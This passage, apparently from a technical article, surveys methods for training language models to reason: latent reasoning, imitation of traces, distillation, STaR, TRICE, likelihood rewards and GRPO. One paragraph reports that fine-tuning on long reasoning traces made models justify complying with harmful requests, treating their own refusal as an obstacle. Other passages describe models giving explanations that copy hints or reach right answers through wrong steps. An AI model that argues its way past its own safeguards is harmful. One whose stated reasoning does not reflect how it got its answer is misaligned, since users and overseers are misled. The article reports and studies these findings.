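A pretrained model behaved similarly at first. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on GSM8K, including worked solutions in 5% of the examples. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned with worked solutions in every example. Accuracy then rose further, and the model's solutions stopped resembling the fine-tuning examples. The researchers suspect that the model was drawing on its pretraining, which the parity calculation doesn't cover.

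### Whether the words matter

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, test whether writing out steps helps only because it adds computation. Each dot gives the model another pass through its layers, but the dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it carries no result back to the first layer. Filler therefore adds parallel computation but not serial depth. In 2022, Wei and colleagues prompted models to write dots in place of worked steps, and accuracy was about the same as without steps.

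A pause token is a filler token whose effect the model learns in training. Zelikman and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Goyal and colleagues in which a single learned pause token improved performance, but in their own work they found that reasoning in language helped significantly more.

A model can also carry results forward without words. As it processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, and normally the model uses the last layer's hidden state only to choose the next token. A method called Coconut instead feeds that hidden state back in as the model's next input, without choosing a token. This preserves the serial depth that filler lacks. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs about looped transformers, which also reuse their hidden states, by running the same layers on them repeatedly. With as many iterations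 as a written trace has steps, they can carry out any deterministic computation that the trace can, and when that number is logarithmic, they can do strictly more.

Results in practice have been weaker. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *ReGuLaR* that earlier methods of this kind were often much less accurate than written reasoning, because nothing guided what the hidden states should contain. Their method turns each sentence of a written solution into an image, converts the image into a list of numbers with a vision model, and trains the hidden states to stay close to those numbers. With a Llama model of 1 billion weights, it solved 34.9% of the problems in an augmented version of GSM8K using 3.7 hidden steps on average, while Coconut solved 20.5% using six.

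That comparison includes no model that reasons in writing. The claim that ReGuLaR can beat written traces is based on a different task, describing molecules, where its training solutions included drawings of the molecules. Without the drawings, it did about as well as written traces while using one hidden step instead of around 300 tokens. These models are small, so the results are weak evidence of what larger ones could do.

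Even here, the training depended on written solutions. Balesni and colleagues explain that when the reasoning is in text, ordinary training provides a signal for every step, but when it is in hidden states, the signal comes only from the answer. They tried to supply the missing signal by training a middle layer of Llama 3 8B to represent the unnamed spouse, but the model still couldn't answer without writing out its reasoning. The theory shows that a model could do the intermediate steps without words, but so far those steps have been much easier to train when written out.

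## Imitating reasoning written by people or stronger models

The most direct way to train a model to write out steps is to give it finished traces to imitate. In supervised fine-tuning on traces, each example consists of a question, a trace and a final answer, and training lowers this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the question, and the *y*'s are the tokens of the trace followed by the tokens of the answer. Trainers usually leave the question's tokens out of the sum because the model has to learn to answer questions, not write them.

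The training loss gives every token the same weight, so a connecting word counts as much as the number on which the solution depends. If the trace has 200 tokens and the answer has one, over 99% of the terms in the loss come from the trace. The model also learns to continue only good solutions, because in training it predicts each token from the earlier tokens of the solution it was given. At test time it has to continue its own text, which may contain mistakes. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, noted that models had no mechanism for correcting their own errors, so they soon could not recover once a solution went wrong.

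### Before the answer, after it, or separately

When an explanation comes before the answer, the model can use it as working. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 6 billion weights on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained to write full solutions, and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. An explanation that comes after the answer can't affect that answer, although learning to explain may still improve the model's weights.

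A trainer can also split each example in two. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, used one prefix to request the answer and another to request the explanation, and minimised the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

A model can learn to give answers and write explanations as two separate tasks, so that it doesn't need to write an explanation at test time. One study trained a T5 model with 220 million weights this way, using explanations from PaLM. It scored 49.6% on ANLI, where the model judges whether one text follows from another. The score was 43.5% when the model learned to write the explanation and then the answer, and 43.6% when it trained on answers alone. The model trained on separate tasks wrote no steps before answering, so its six-point gain must have come from the explanations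 helping training find better weights, not from extra computation at test time.

Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, compared these arrangements on Chinese tasks such as classifying topics and detecting a writer's stance. A commercial model was given the correct labels in its prompts and wrote about 250,000 explanations. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen1.5 models on one task at a time. The table shows average percentage scores over five tasks.

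| What the model learned to write | 0.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| The explanation, then the answer | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| The answer, then the explanation | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Each in its own example, with one average loss | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Each in its own example, with two average losses | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

In the last two rows, the models answered directly at test time. Only the last arrangement beat training on answers alone at every model size, and its lead was less than half a point for the two larger models. It averages the loss separately over answer tokens and explanation tokens, which keeps long explanations from outweighing one-word answers.

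Explaining first lowered the scores even of models trained this way. Annotators examined 400 questions that a 7B model got wrong only when it explained first, and found that most of the errors were misreadings of the text, not faulty logic. Such tasks often depend on one part of the text, and analysing all of it gives a model more chances to misread something. Explanations were more useful for small models on new types of task. The smallest model initially scored 15.0% on reading comprehension, which was not in its training. Training on the answers to other tasks raised its score to 28.2%, and including explanations in that training raised it to 39.4%.

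### Buying reasoning from people

To collect their 2019 commonsense explanations, Rajani and colleagues showed crowdworkers the right answer to each question and asked why it was right. Their software rejected explanations of fewer than four words, and they replaced formulaic ones, such as the claim that an answer was the only correct option. Even so, people who saw an explanation without its question picked the right answer only about 52% of the time. The method's ten-point gain also disappeared on a harder version of the benchmark, which had five answer choices instead of three. There the classifier scored 55.7% with generated explanations and 56.7% without them.

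Cobbe and colleagues checked GSM8K more carefully. Contractors wrote the problems and solutions, other workers solved the problems again, and the team fixed or discarded any problem where the answers differed. When they checked a smaller sample again, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems. These checks compared only final answers, so they would not catch a wrong step that led to the right answer.

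The resulting 7,500 training solutions were far too few for the models of 2021. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need about 10¹⁶ weights to solve 80% of the test problems, or that GPT-3 would need at least 100 times as much data, which is 750,000 written solutions. The forecast did not account for better models, and by 2024 some prompted models with seven or eight billion weights scored over 80%.

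Over 100 passes through the same solutions, the 6-billion-weight model's accuracy with a single guess kept rising, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then fell sharply. The model had become overconfident, and its guesses covered fewer possible solutions.

Solutions like these also present finished work, so they rarely show an author trying something, noticing that it fails and going back. In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI alignment, offered to pay people to write out their thinking. Its Visible Thoughts Project aimed to test whether training on written thoughts makes language models easier to understand, with greater capability as a possible side effect (MIRI, 2021).

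The project asked for text adventures in which the author, acting as the game's narrator, recorded the thoughts behind each passage, such as what a character knows or what the player is probably wondering. A model trained on these adventures would write thoughts first and then use them to write the story. An observer could read the thoughts to predict what came next, or edit them to change it.

MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten stories and $1 million for a further 100. Each story was to have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, mostly thoughts. MIRI estimated that a skilled author would need two months per story, or roughly 20 author-years for the whole dataset. By January 2022 it had one successful partial example, and in May 2024 it closed the project. MIRI's *May 2024 newsletter* (2024) says that neither the dataset nor an organisation to build it had come about, and that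 data useful in 2022 might no longer be useful over two years later. By 2024, researchers could get traces from language models far more cheaply.

### Small students of large teachers

In distillation, another model, usually a stronger one, writes the reasoning instead of a person. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, prompted a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with "Let's think step by step", discarded solutions with wrong final answers, and fine-tuned smaller models on the rest. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the teacher and of a 6.7-billion-parameter student.

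| Task | Student, prompted with worked examples | Student, trained on answers | Student, trained on one trace per question | Student, trained on up to 8 or 64 traces per question | Teacher, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 10.0 | 15.0 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 78.9 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 11.3 | 20.7 | 12.7 | 30.3 | 64.7 |
| GSM8K | 2.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 | – | 40.3 |
| Date Understanding | 12.8 | 14.4 | 60.4 | 83.8 | 73.9 |
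| CommonsenseQA | 24.7 | 76.2 | 56.8 | – | 61.8 |

Training on traces beat prompting on all five tasks, but it barely helped on GSM8K. On CommonsenseQA, training on answers alone worked much better than training on traces, which fits the results of Shi and colleagues. Sampling several traces for each question helped wherever the researchers tried it, probably because a student model trained on several routes to an answer depends less on one wording.

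The student beat its teacher on Date Understanding, but this is less impressive than it looks because the student had trained on that task and the teacher had only a prompt. Many of these datasets also use the same question templates for training and testing. When Ho and colleagues kept the templates separate, the students still had meaningful ability.

Hsieh and colleagues' best-known result also compares a model trained for one task with a prompted general-purpose model. A T5 model with 770 million weights, trained on reasoning as well as answers, beat a prompted PaLM about 700 times its size on ANLI using 80% of the available data. The same T5 model trained on answers alone did not match PaLM even with all the data.

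### R1's students and s1

By 2025 the teachers were reasoning models, whose long traces included steps that checked or reconsidered earlier ones. *DeepSeek-R1* reports fine-tuning six smaller models on about 800,000 samples for two to three epochs (passes through the data). Four were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and two were Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. DeepSeek trained them by imitation instead of running reinforcement learning on each one.

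*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review, reports that DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on smaller models, and that the distilled students did better. This is good evidence that a developer who already has strong traces should start by copying them. It is weaker evidence that imitation is more efficient overall, because the students benefited from the reinforcement learning DeepSeek had already used to train the teacher.

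A student model can learn from far fewer than 800,000 examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 questions for difficulty, diversity and quality, and paired them with traces from a Google reasoning model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set. With some control over the length of its reasoning, the resulting model scored up to 27% higher than OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics.

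To control the length, the researchers either cut the reasoning off at a limit or appended "Wait" when the model was about to stop. These interventions raised accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, from 50% to 57%, a difference of two problems. *It's Not That Simple* (2025) found that s1's apparent improvement with longer reasoning came mainly, and perhaps entirely, from the cut-offs, which lowered accuracy by forcing the model to stop early.

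A thousand examples can't contain much new mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which includes the s1 work, concludes that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained weights. But the student model had already been instruction-tuned, so some of that ability may have come from its earlier post-training.

The best teacher also depends on the student. Ho and colleagues compared four versions of GPT-3 as teachers, all with 175 billion weights, and found that better teachers produced better students. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) compared teachers of different sizes and found that small students learned more from smaller teachers, while large students learned more from larger ones. A correct trace can apparently still be too hard for a small model to imitate usefully.

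### Does imitation only memorise?

Chu and colleagues (2025) summarized their experiments on synthetic tasks as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", meaning that supervised fine-tuning teaches the training task while reinforcement learning teaches something that transfers. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that these experiments used no long reasoning traces, and that a later study with similar results trained only briefly. They fine-tuned base models on 20,480 mathematics questions with long traces from Qwen3-32B that reached correct answers, then tested the models on other subjects.

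After one epoch, the results resembled the earlier findings. Qwen3-14B had improved substantially at mathematics, made limited gains in code and science, and become worse at following instructions. Over eight epochs, accuracy on several benchmarks outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's level.

The length of the responses helps explain this dip. Early in training, responses became much longer, but the model kept exploring unproductive paths. As accuracy recovered, the responses became shorter and the correct ones contained more checking. The model seems to imitate the length of the traces before it learns to use that length productively. Anyone who stopped training during the dip would conclude that imitation doesn't transfer.

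Repeating examples improved the results. With the number and size of updates held equal, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME24, while one pass through 20,000 gave 48.0%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 59.9% and 46.8%. Clear overfitting appeared mainly after 16 passes at a high learning rate that never decreased.

Transfer also depended on the training data. This table gives the percentage accuracy of Qwen3-14B after training on each of four datasets of about 20,000 examples.

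| Training data | MATH-500 | AIME24 | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long traces | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same, with only the final write-ups | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| The same questions, with human-written solutions | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
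| Long traces from a number game | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The human-written solutions were short, and some left out steps. Training on them made the model worse on every benchmark in the table, so poor results from experiments that use such data may be due to flaws in the solutions rather than to imitation itself.

The last row is the best evidence that something other than subject matter transfers. In the game, called Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, which takes trial and error. Its traces contain almost no mathematical knowledge beyond arithmetic, yet they helped more with competition problems than polished write-ups of real mathematics did. Part of the advantage may be that models trained on long traces write more before they answer, and the comparison doesn't separate that effect from better reasoning.

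A student model must already have enough ability to benefit from imitation. When trained on the same data, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights improved less than the one with 14 billion, and the one with 1.7 billion gained or lost only slightly on every benchmark. Size isn't the only factor, since InternLM2.5, which has 20 billion weights but was weaker at reasoning before training, gained less than one point on MATH-500 from the Countdown traces.

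Ren and colleagues also compared imitation with reinforcement learning on the same base model, questions and number of updates. Imitation did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, while results on general abilities were mixed. They caution that the two runs did not use equal compute and that reinforcement learning is sensitive to how the reward is designed. The experiment therefore doesn't show which method is better in general, but it is evidence against the claim that imitation can only teach a model to memorise.

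Training on long mathematical reasoning traces also made all three models tested more likely to comply with harmful requests. Training on the same data without the traces had a much smaller effect. After training on the traces, 67.3% of responses contained justifications such as "for educational purposes", compared with 31.0% after training without them and 6.3% for the base model. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and now treated its own refusal as an obstacle.

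### Copying the form without the function

The loss measures how closely the student's text matches the given text, not whether a step is true or whether a check would have caught a mistake. This can lead to results like those of the 1.7B Qwen3 model, which kept writing long responses even late in training, without the gains in accuracy that the larger models got from the same traces.

Filtering by the final answer removes only some of the bad examples. Ho and colleagues found reasoning errors in 27.6% of the teacher's correct solutions to Date Understanding, a multiple-choice task where faulty reasoning can easily lead to the right option. Their tests suggested that these flawed solutions can still help a student reach correct answers, so a student's better scores aren't evidence that it learned from sound reasoning.

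The loss also doesn't require the answer to depend on the trace. A student can learn to write a plausible explanation while taking its answer from cues in the question. Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *PINTO*, note that earlier methods for training models to explain themselves had no mechanism to prevent this. To prevent it, they use a frozen model to write the explanations and train a second model to be less confident in its answer when the explanation is hidden or scrambled.

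## Learning from the model's own successful reasoning

A model can also produce its own training examples. It attempts questions with known answers, and the trainer uses the attempts that succeed. This requires no human author or stronger teacher, but it is unclear which traces deserve credit, because many can lead to the same right answer and the dataset contains only the answer. The unrecorded trace is what statisticians call a hidden variable, and most of the methods below come from standard ways of learning with one.

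### The trace as a hidden variable

For a question *x* with the right answer *y*, the model's chance of success is a sum over every possible trace *z*:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z)$$

Suppose the model could write only three traces.

| Trace | Chance of writing it | Chance of the right answer after it | Product | Share of all right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
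| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.30 | 1.0 |

The model is right 30% of the time. Dividing each product by this total gives the last column, the posterior *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*), which is the probability of each trace once we know that the answer was right.

A real model has far too many possible traces for anyone to compute this sum, but sampling from the posterior is simple. In 1,000 attempts, the model writes trace A about 600 times and reaches the right answer in 60 of them. Trace B leads to 150 right answers and trace C to 90. If the trainer discards every attempt with a wrong answer, the remaining 300 traces are 20% A, 50% B and 30% C, matching the last column.

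Now suppose that fine-tuning changes only how often the model writes each trace, to match these new proportions. Writing the better traces more often raises accuracy from 30% to 54%. A second round raises it to 69%, and further rounds bring it close to 90% as the model comes to write trace C almost every time.

### STaR

The best-known early version of this loop is STaR. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied it to GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion weights. Each round has four steps:

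1. Place about ten worked examples before each training question, and let the model write a trace and an answer.
2. Keep the traces that end in the right answer.
3. Return to the failed questions with the right answer marked in the prompt as a hint. Keep the new trace if it reaches that answer, but delete the hint from the stored example.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, then use the result for the next round.

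Restarting training from the original model in each round reduces overfitting. The loop stops making progress once the model can't solve any new questions, unless the model is given the correct answer as a hint. It can then work backwards from the answer to a trace that it would rarely have found from the question alone.

STaR only approximates sampling from the posterior, because it makes one greedy attempt at each question instead of many random ones. On the question in the table, greedy decoding would pick trace A and then probably give a wrong answer. Without the hint, STaR would then learn nothing from this question, even though the model can solve it 30% of the time.

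The table shows GPT-J's accuracy in per cent.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with examples that show only answers | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| Prompted with worked examples | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

STaR roughly doubled the accuracy of prompting on CommonsenseQA and more than tripled it on GSM8K. On adding numbers of up to five digits, it reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds of training, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers alone. Prompting scored under 1% on two-digit sums, and one round of training with hints raised this to 32%.

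These gains look smaller next to other results. Cobbe and colleagues trained a GPT-3 model of the same size on human-written solutions, and it solved 20.6% of the GSM8K problems, nearly twice STaR's score. On CommonsenseQA, Ho and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter student model reached 76.2% after training on answers alone, so the 60.0% baseline for GPT-J may be weak. Neither comparison is exact, because the models differ.

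The loop also works only if the model already succeeds more often than chance. With GPT-2, a smaller and older model, the loop failed to start even on arithmetic. Zelikman and colleagues later extended the idea from questions with answers to ordinary text.

### TRICE and learning from failures

In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) aim to maximise the average log-probability of the correct answer, log *p*(*y* | *x*), over all questions, which is the maximum-likelihood objective. Its gradient depends only on reasoning traces that lead to the correct answer, so training requires one for every question at every update, and finding a new one for a hard question takes a lot of computation.

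TRICE keeps one trace per question in memory. Whenever a question comes up, the current model writes a new trace, which replaces the old one only if it reaches the right answer. The update then makes the stored trace more likely. This is a simple case of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that approach a distribution through a series of small random replacements. With the model held fixed, the distribution of stored traces converges to the posterior. In practice the model keeps changing, and traces for hard questions can be out of date because replacing one takes 1/*p* attempts on average, where *p* is the model's probability of solving the question.

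Once TRICE has stored one successful reasoning trace for a question, that question contributes to every update in which it appears, even if the model rarely solves it. TRICE left about 1% of the GSM8K training questions without a usable trace, compared with about a fifth for STaR.

The basic version ignores the new trace when it fails. The full version subtracts a second term:

$$\hat g = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z_{\text{stored}} \mid x) - \beta\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z_{\text{new}} \mid x)$$

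Here β estimates how often the model currently succeeds. Probabilities sum to 1, so no update can make every trace more likely. The second term therefore averages to zero over the model's own samples and, like the baseline in REINFORCE, only makes the updates less noisy.

After a success, the stored and new traces are the same, and the trace gets a weight of 1 − β. After a failure, the update makes the stored trace more likely, with a weight of 1, and the failed trace less likely, with a weight of −β. If the model is right 90% of the time, β is 0.9, so a success gets a weight of 0.1 and a failed trace gets −0.9. If it is right 10% of the time, the weights are 0.9 and −0.1. Failures are informative about what to avoid when they are rare, but mostly noise when the model nearly always fails.

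Phan and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2-M, a mid-sized Google model. They tuned a "soft prompt", a sequence of input vectors placed before the question, and left the model's weights unchanged, so the experiment falls between prompting and training. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| What the soft prompt was tuned with | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard (27 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 19.4 | 70.4 |
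| Human-written solutions | 58.6 | – |
| STaR | 53.5 | 62.0 |
| The successes among four attempts per question | 77.9 | 64.6 |
| TRICE, ignoring failures | 72.8 | 67.8 |
| TRICE, full version | 74.7 | 72.8 |

Learning from failures added two points on GSM8K and five on BIG-Bench Hard. Plain filtering scored three points higher than TRICE on GSM8K in Phan and colleagues' own results, although they conclude that TRICE outperforms it. On BIG-Bench Hard, where most tasks had only 150 training examples, STaR did worse than training on answers alone. The model had memorised one fixed set of traces, which it then reproduced in the next round.

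Training on the model's own traces also worked much better than training on human-written ones on GSM8K. Phan and colleagues suggest that a model trained to imitate human solutions mostly learns their style, because the wording of a solution contains far more information than the reasoning behind it.

### Right answers from wrong traces

These methods let through flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer, as did the filter that Ho and colleagues applied to their teacher's solutions. One GSM8K problem asks how many letters are in Samantha's last name. It is three letters shorter than Bobbie's, and Bobbie's would be twice as long as Jamie Grey's if it lost two letters. "Grey" has four letters, so Bobbie's name has 2 × 4 + 2 = 10 and Samantha's has 7. The model tuned with TRICE counted five letters in "Grey", doubled them to 10 and did not add the two letters back. The two mistakes cancelled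 out, so it still answered 7.

Such luck is rare when the answer can be any number and common when there are few options. Suppose a model writes a sound trace 10% of the time, which always leads to the right answer, and otherwise writes a useless one and guesses. The share of useless traces among those that pass the filter is then

- 82% for yes-or-no questions,
- 64% for questions with five options,
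- under 1% for questions with 1,000 equally likely answers.

STaR's filter checks only the final answer, and CommonsenseQA has five options, so a trace with bad reasoning can pass by luck. In one question, a squirrel had run home and the model had to say what a small dog was likely to be barking up. Its trace passed even though the only reason it gave for answering "tree" was that squirrels are not small dogs. Zelikman and colleagues sampled at low temperature partly to reduce such cases. At higher temperatures the model reached more right answers through wrong reasoning, and its written workings for addition became nonsensical.

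Hints can also cause this failure, because a model with the answer in its prompt can copy it. In some experiments, Zelikman and colleagues included hinted examples in the training data, and the model learned that the hint was always right. In one trace, it explained that people wait for flights at an airport, then gave the hinted answer, "train station". Phan and colleagues saw the same copying in a variant of their method that trained a separate guide to write traces when given the answer. On a problem about renovating a house, the guide calculated a loss of $10,000 and then wrote the correct profit, $70,000.

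Some evidence suggests that traces improve anyway. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank GPT-J's explanations from before and after STaR, using questions the model had answered correctly both times. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the later explanation higher. They judged how well an explanation justified the answer, not whether the model had used it to reach that answer.

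### The bias toward easy questions

Phan and colleagues pointed out that STaR tends to give up on difficult questions, because its objective is the chance of success and not the logarithm of that chance. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, derive the same bias for a wider family of methods. They start from a lower limit on the log-likelihood:

$$\log p(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big)$$

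Here *q* is any distribution over traces, such as that of a second model with the right answer in its prompt. The KL divergence measures how far *q* is from the ordinary model's distribution, and is zero if they are identical. The limit therefore rewards traces that make the right answer likely, but penalises those that the ordinary model would be unlikely to write by itself.

With the three traces above, the true value is log 0.30, or −1.20. If *q* copies the model's own proportions (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1), the limit is −1.60. If *q* is the posterior (0.2, 0.5 and 0.3), the limit equals the true value. The better *q* matches the posterior, the closer the trainer comes to maximising the real objective.

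Zhou and colleagues show that filtering and reinforcement learning both move the model's traces toward the posterior. The methods differ in how they weight each question according to the model's accuracy *p* on it.

| Method | Weight | Question solved 90% of the time | Question solved 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, or reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 | *p* | 0.9 | 0.1 |
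| GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning | √(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | 3 | 0.33 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a model attempts two questions ten times each, and filtering keeps only the correct traces. If the model solves the easy question about nine times and the hard one about once, the easy question adds about nine times as many traces to the training set and so counts for more. If the trainer first averages over each question's traces, both questions count equally, and filtering approximates maximum likelihood instead.

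The weights exaggerate the effect on the model, though. When it already solves a question 90% of the time, its traces are close to the posterior, so training has little left to change. In the simplest case, a single number sets the log-odds of success on each question, and the pull toward the posterior is 1 − *p*. Multiplying this pull by the weights gives 0.09 under ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.3 under GRPO, whether the model solves the question 90% or 10% of the time. Under maximum likelihood, the result is 0.1 for the easy question and 0.9 for the hard one. In this case, the other two methods favor easy questions only in comparison with maximum likelihood.

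The method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* gets closer to maximum likelihood as the number of samples per question grows, and models trained with it needed up to 20 times less sampling at test time than models trained with GRPO. But reweighting can't help when every attempt fails. If a model solves a question 1% of the time, eight attempts have an 8% chance of including a success.

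Zhou and colleagues got round this by using the answer as a hint. They fine-tuned one model to reason from the question alone and a second to write traces with the answer in its prompt. When they trained the second model directly on the limit above, it tended to leak the answer into its traces, so they trained it on successful traces that the first model might have written. The second model then wrote eight traces per question. Traces scored higher if they led to right answers and if the first model gave them a higher probability. The researchers trained the final model on the highest-scoring trace for each question, together with the original trace in the dataset.

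| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics (average of 5 benchmarks) | Code, science and general knowledge (average of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 18.3 |
| Imitating the original traces | 51.4 | 40.4 |
| Adding new traces written without hints | 48.2 | 37.8 |
| Adding new traces written with hints | 55.7 | 46.1 |

The hints clearly helped, since adding new traces generated without them gave worse results than adding none. But most of the improvement came from imitating the original traces, which stronger reasoning models had written. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the gain in mathematics over imitation alone shrank to less than two points.

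### Rewarding traces without a verifier

Many questions, such as how a chemical reaction works, have a reference answer but no program that can check a new one. The hidden-variable formula suggests rewarding each trace with the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer after writing it, which requires no checking. In the first example, traces A, B and C would earn 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, instead of a 1 or a 0 that depends on which answer the model sampled.

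When an answer has several tokens, the trainer has to combine their probabilities into one reward, and the choice of method matters a great deal. For example, a reference answer might have nine easy tokens and one hard one. Without a reasoning trace, the model gives each easy token a probability of 0.99 and the hard one 0.05. A useful trace raises the hard token to 0.90, but it also makes the model slightly less sure of the standard wording, so each easy token falls to 0.90.

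| How the reward combines the ten probabilities | Without a trace | With the useful trace |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Average weighted by difficulty | 0.08 | 0.90 |

Under the plain average, the trace that solves the problem scores almost no higher. The weighted average weights each token by −log of its probability without a trace, so the hard token counts about 300 times as much as an easy one.

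Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, found the corresponding failure in training. Two Llama models trained with RLPR, an earlier method that uses the plain average, soon collapsed into producing short, repetitive traces. The paper's method, Native Reasoning Training, uses either of the other two rewards and gives no credit to a trace that does worse than an empty one.

Wang and colleagues trained base models on 200,000 questions with reference answers. Averaged over nine benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.0 after supervised fine-tuning on the answers, 50.8 with RLPR and 56.2 with the difficulty-weighted reward. On GSM8K the three scores were 29.0, 65.0 and 76.0, while scores on tests of factual recall and instruction following barely changed. They did not test a base model prompted to reason. In Pushkin and colleagues' tests, a Llama 3.1 model of the same size scored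 81.4% on GSM8K with "Let's think step by step", though that model had probably already been through Meta's own post-training. Much of the difficulty-weighted reward's 47-point gain over fine-tuning on GSM8K may therefore come from getting the model to write steps at all.

Likelihood rewards can also be low for good reasoning. If the trace leads naturally to "one half" and the reference answer is "0.5", the model may give the reference a low probability. Zhou and colleagues prove that when an answer has many correct wordings, sampling answers and checking them is usually the less noisy way to estimate a trace's value in the worst case. That requires a verifier, which these methods are meant to avoid.

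*Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem, and the shortage of successes on hard questions, by showing the model the reference answer for half of the traces. The prompt for these traces gives the answer first and then asks for the reasoning. The model writes the other half from the question alone. The reward for each trace is the log-probability of the reference answer, and a KL penalty keeps the traces close to what the model would write without the answer.

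Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on non-mathematical questions. Its average over nine benchmarks, six of them mathematical, rose from 37.8 to 50.2, compared with 47.9 for RLPR, the best of the five earlier methods they tested. Its MATH-500 score rose from 44.7 to 66.3. Showing the answer for 90% of the traces worked better than showing it for 10%, but showing it for half worked better than either. They attribute the 90% version's weaker result to a mismatch with test time, when the model has to reason without the answer.

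## Reinforcement learning on final answers

Likelihood rewards are useful where no program can check an answer. Programs can often check answers in mathematics and programming, and the best-documented reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 learned mainly from such checks. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores each response by its final answer or result, regardless of the reasoning that precedes it. Unlike the filtering in STaR, RLVR also uses failed responses to train the model.

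### The training loop

RLVR repeats four steps:

1. The current model writes several responses to each question in a batch, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A verifier checks each result. In mathematics, a program finds the final answer in an agreed place, such as a box, and compares it with the reference. In programming, it runs the submitted code on test cases. A right answer usually earns 1 and a wrong one 0.
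3. The trainer compares each reward with the rewards of the other responses to the same question.
4. An update makes the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The updated model then writes the next batch. Somebody still has to supply questions with checkable answers.

### The GRPO objective

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a common way to carry out the last two steps. For a question *x*, the model writes a group of *G* responses, *y*₁ to *y*_G, which earn rewards *R*₁ to *R*_G. The advantage of a response is its reward relative to the group:

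$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here "std" is the standard deviation. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give an objective equivalent to this one, which training maximises:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big)\right]$$

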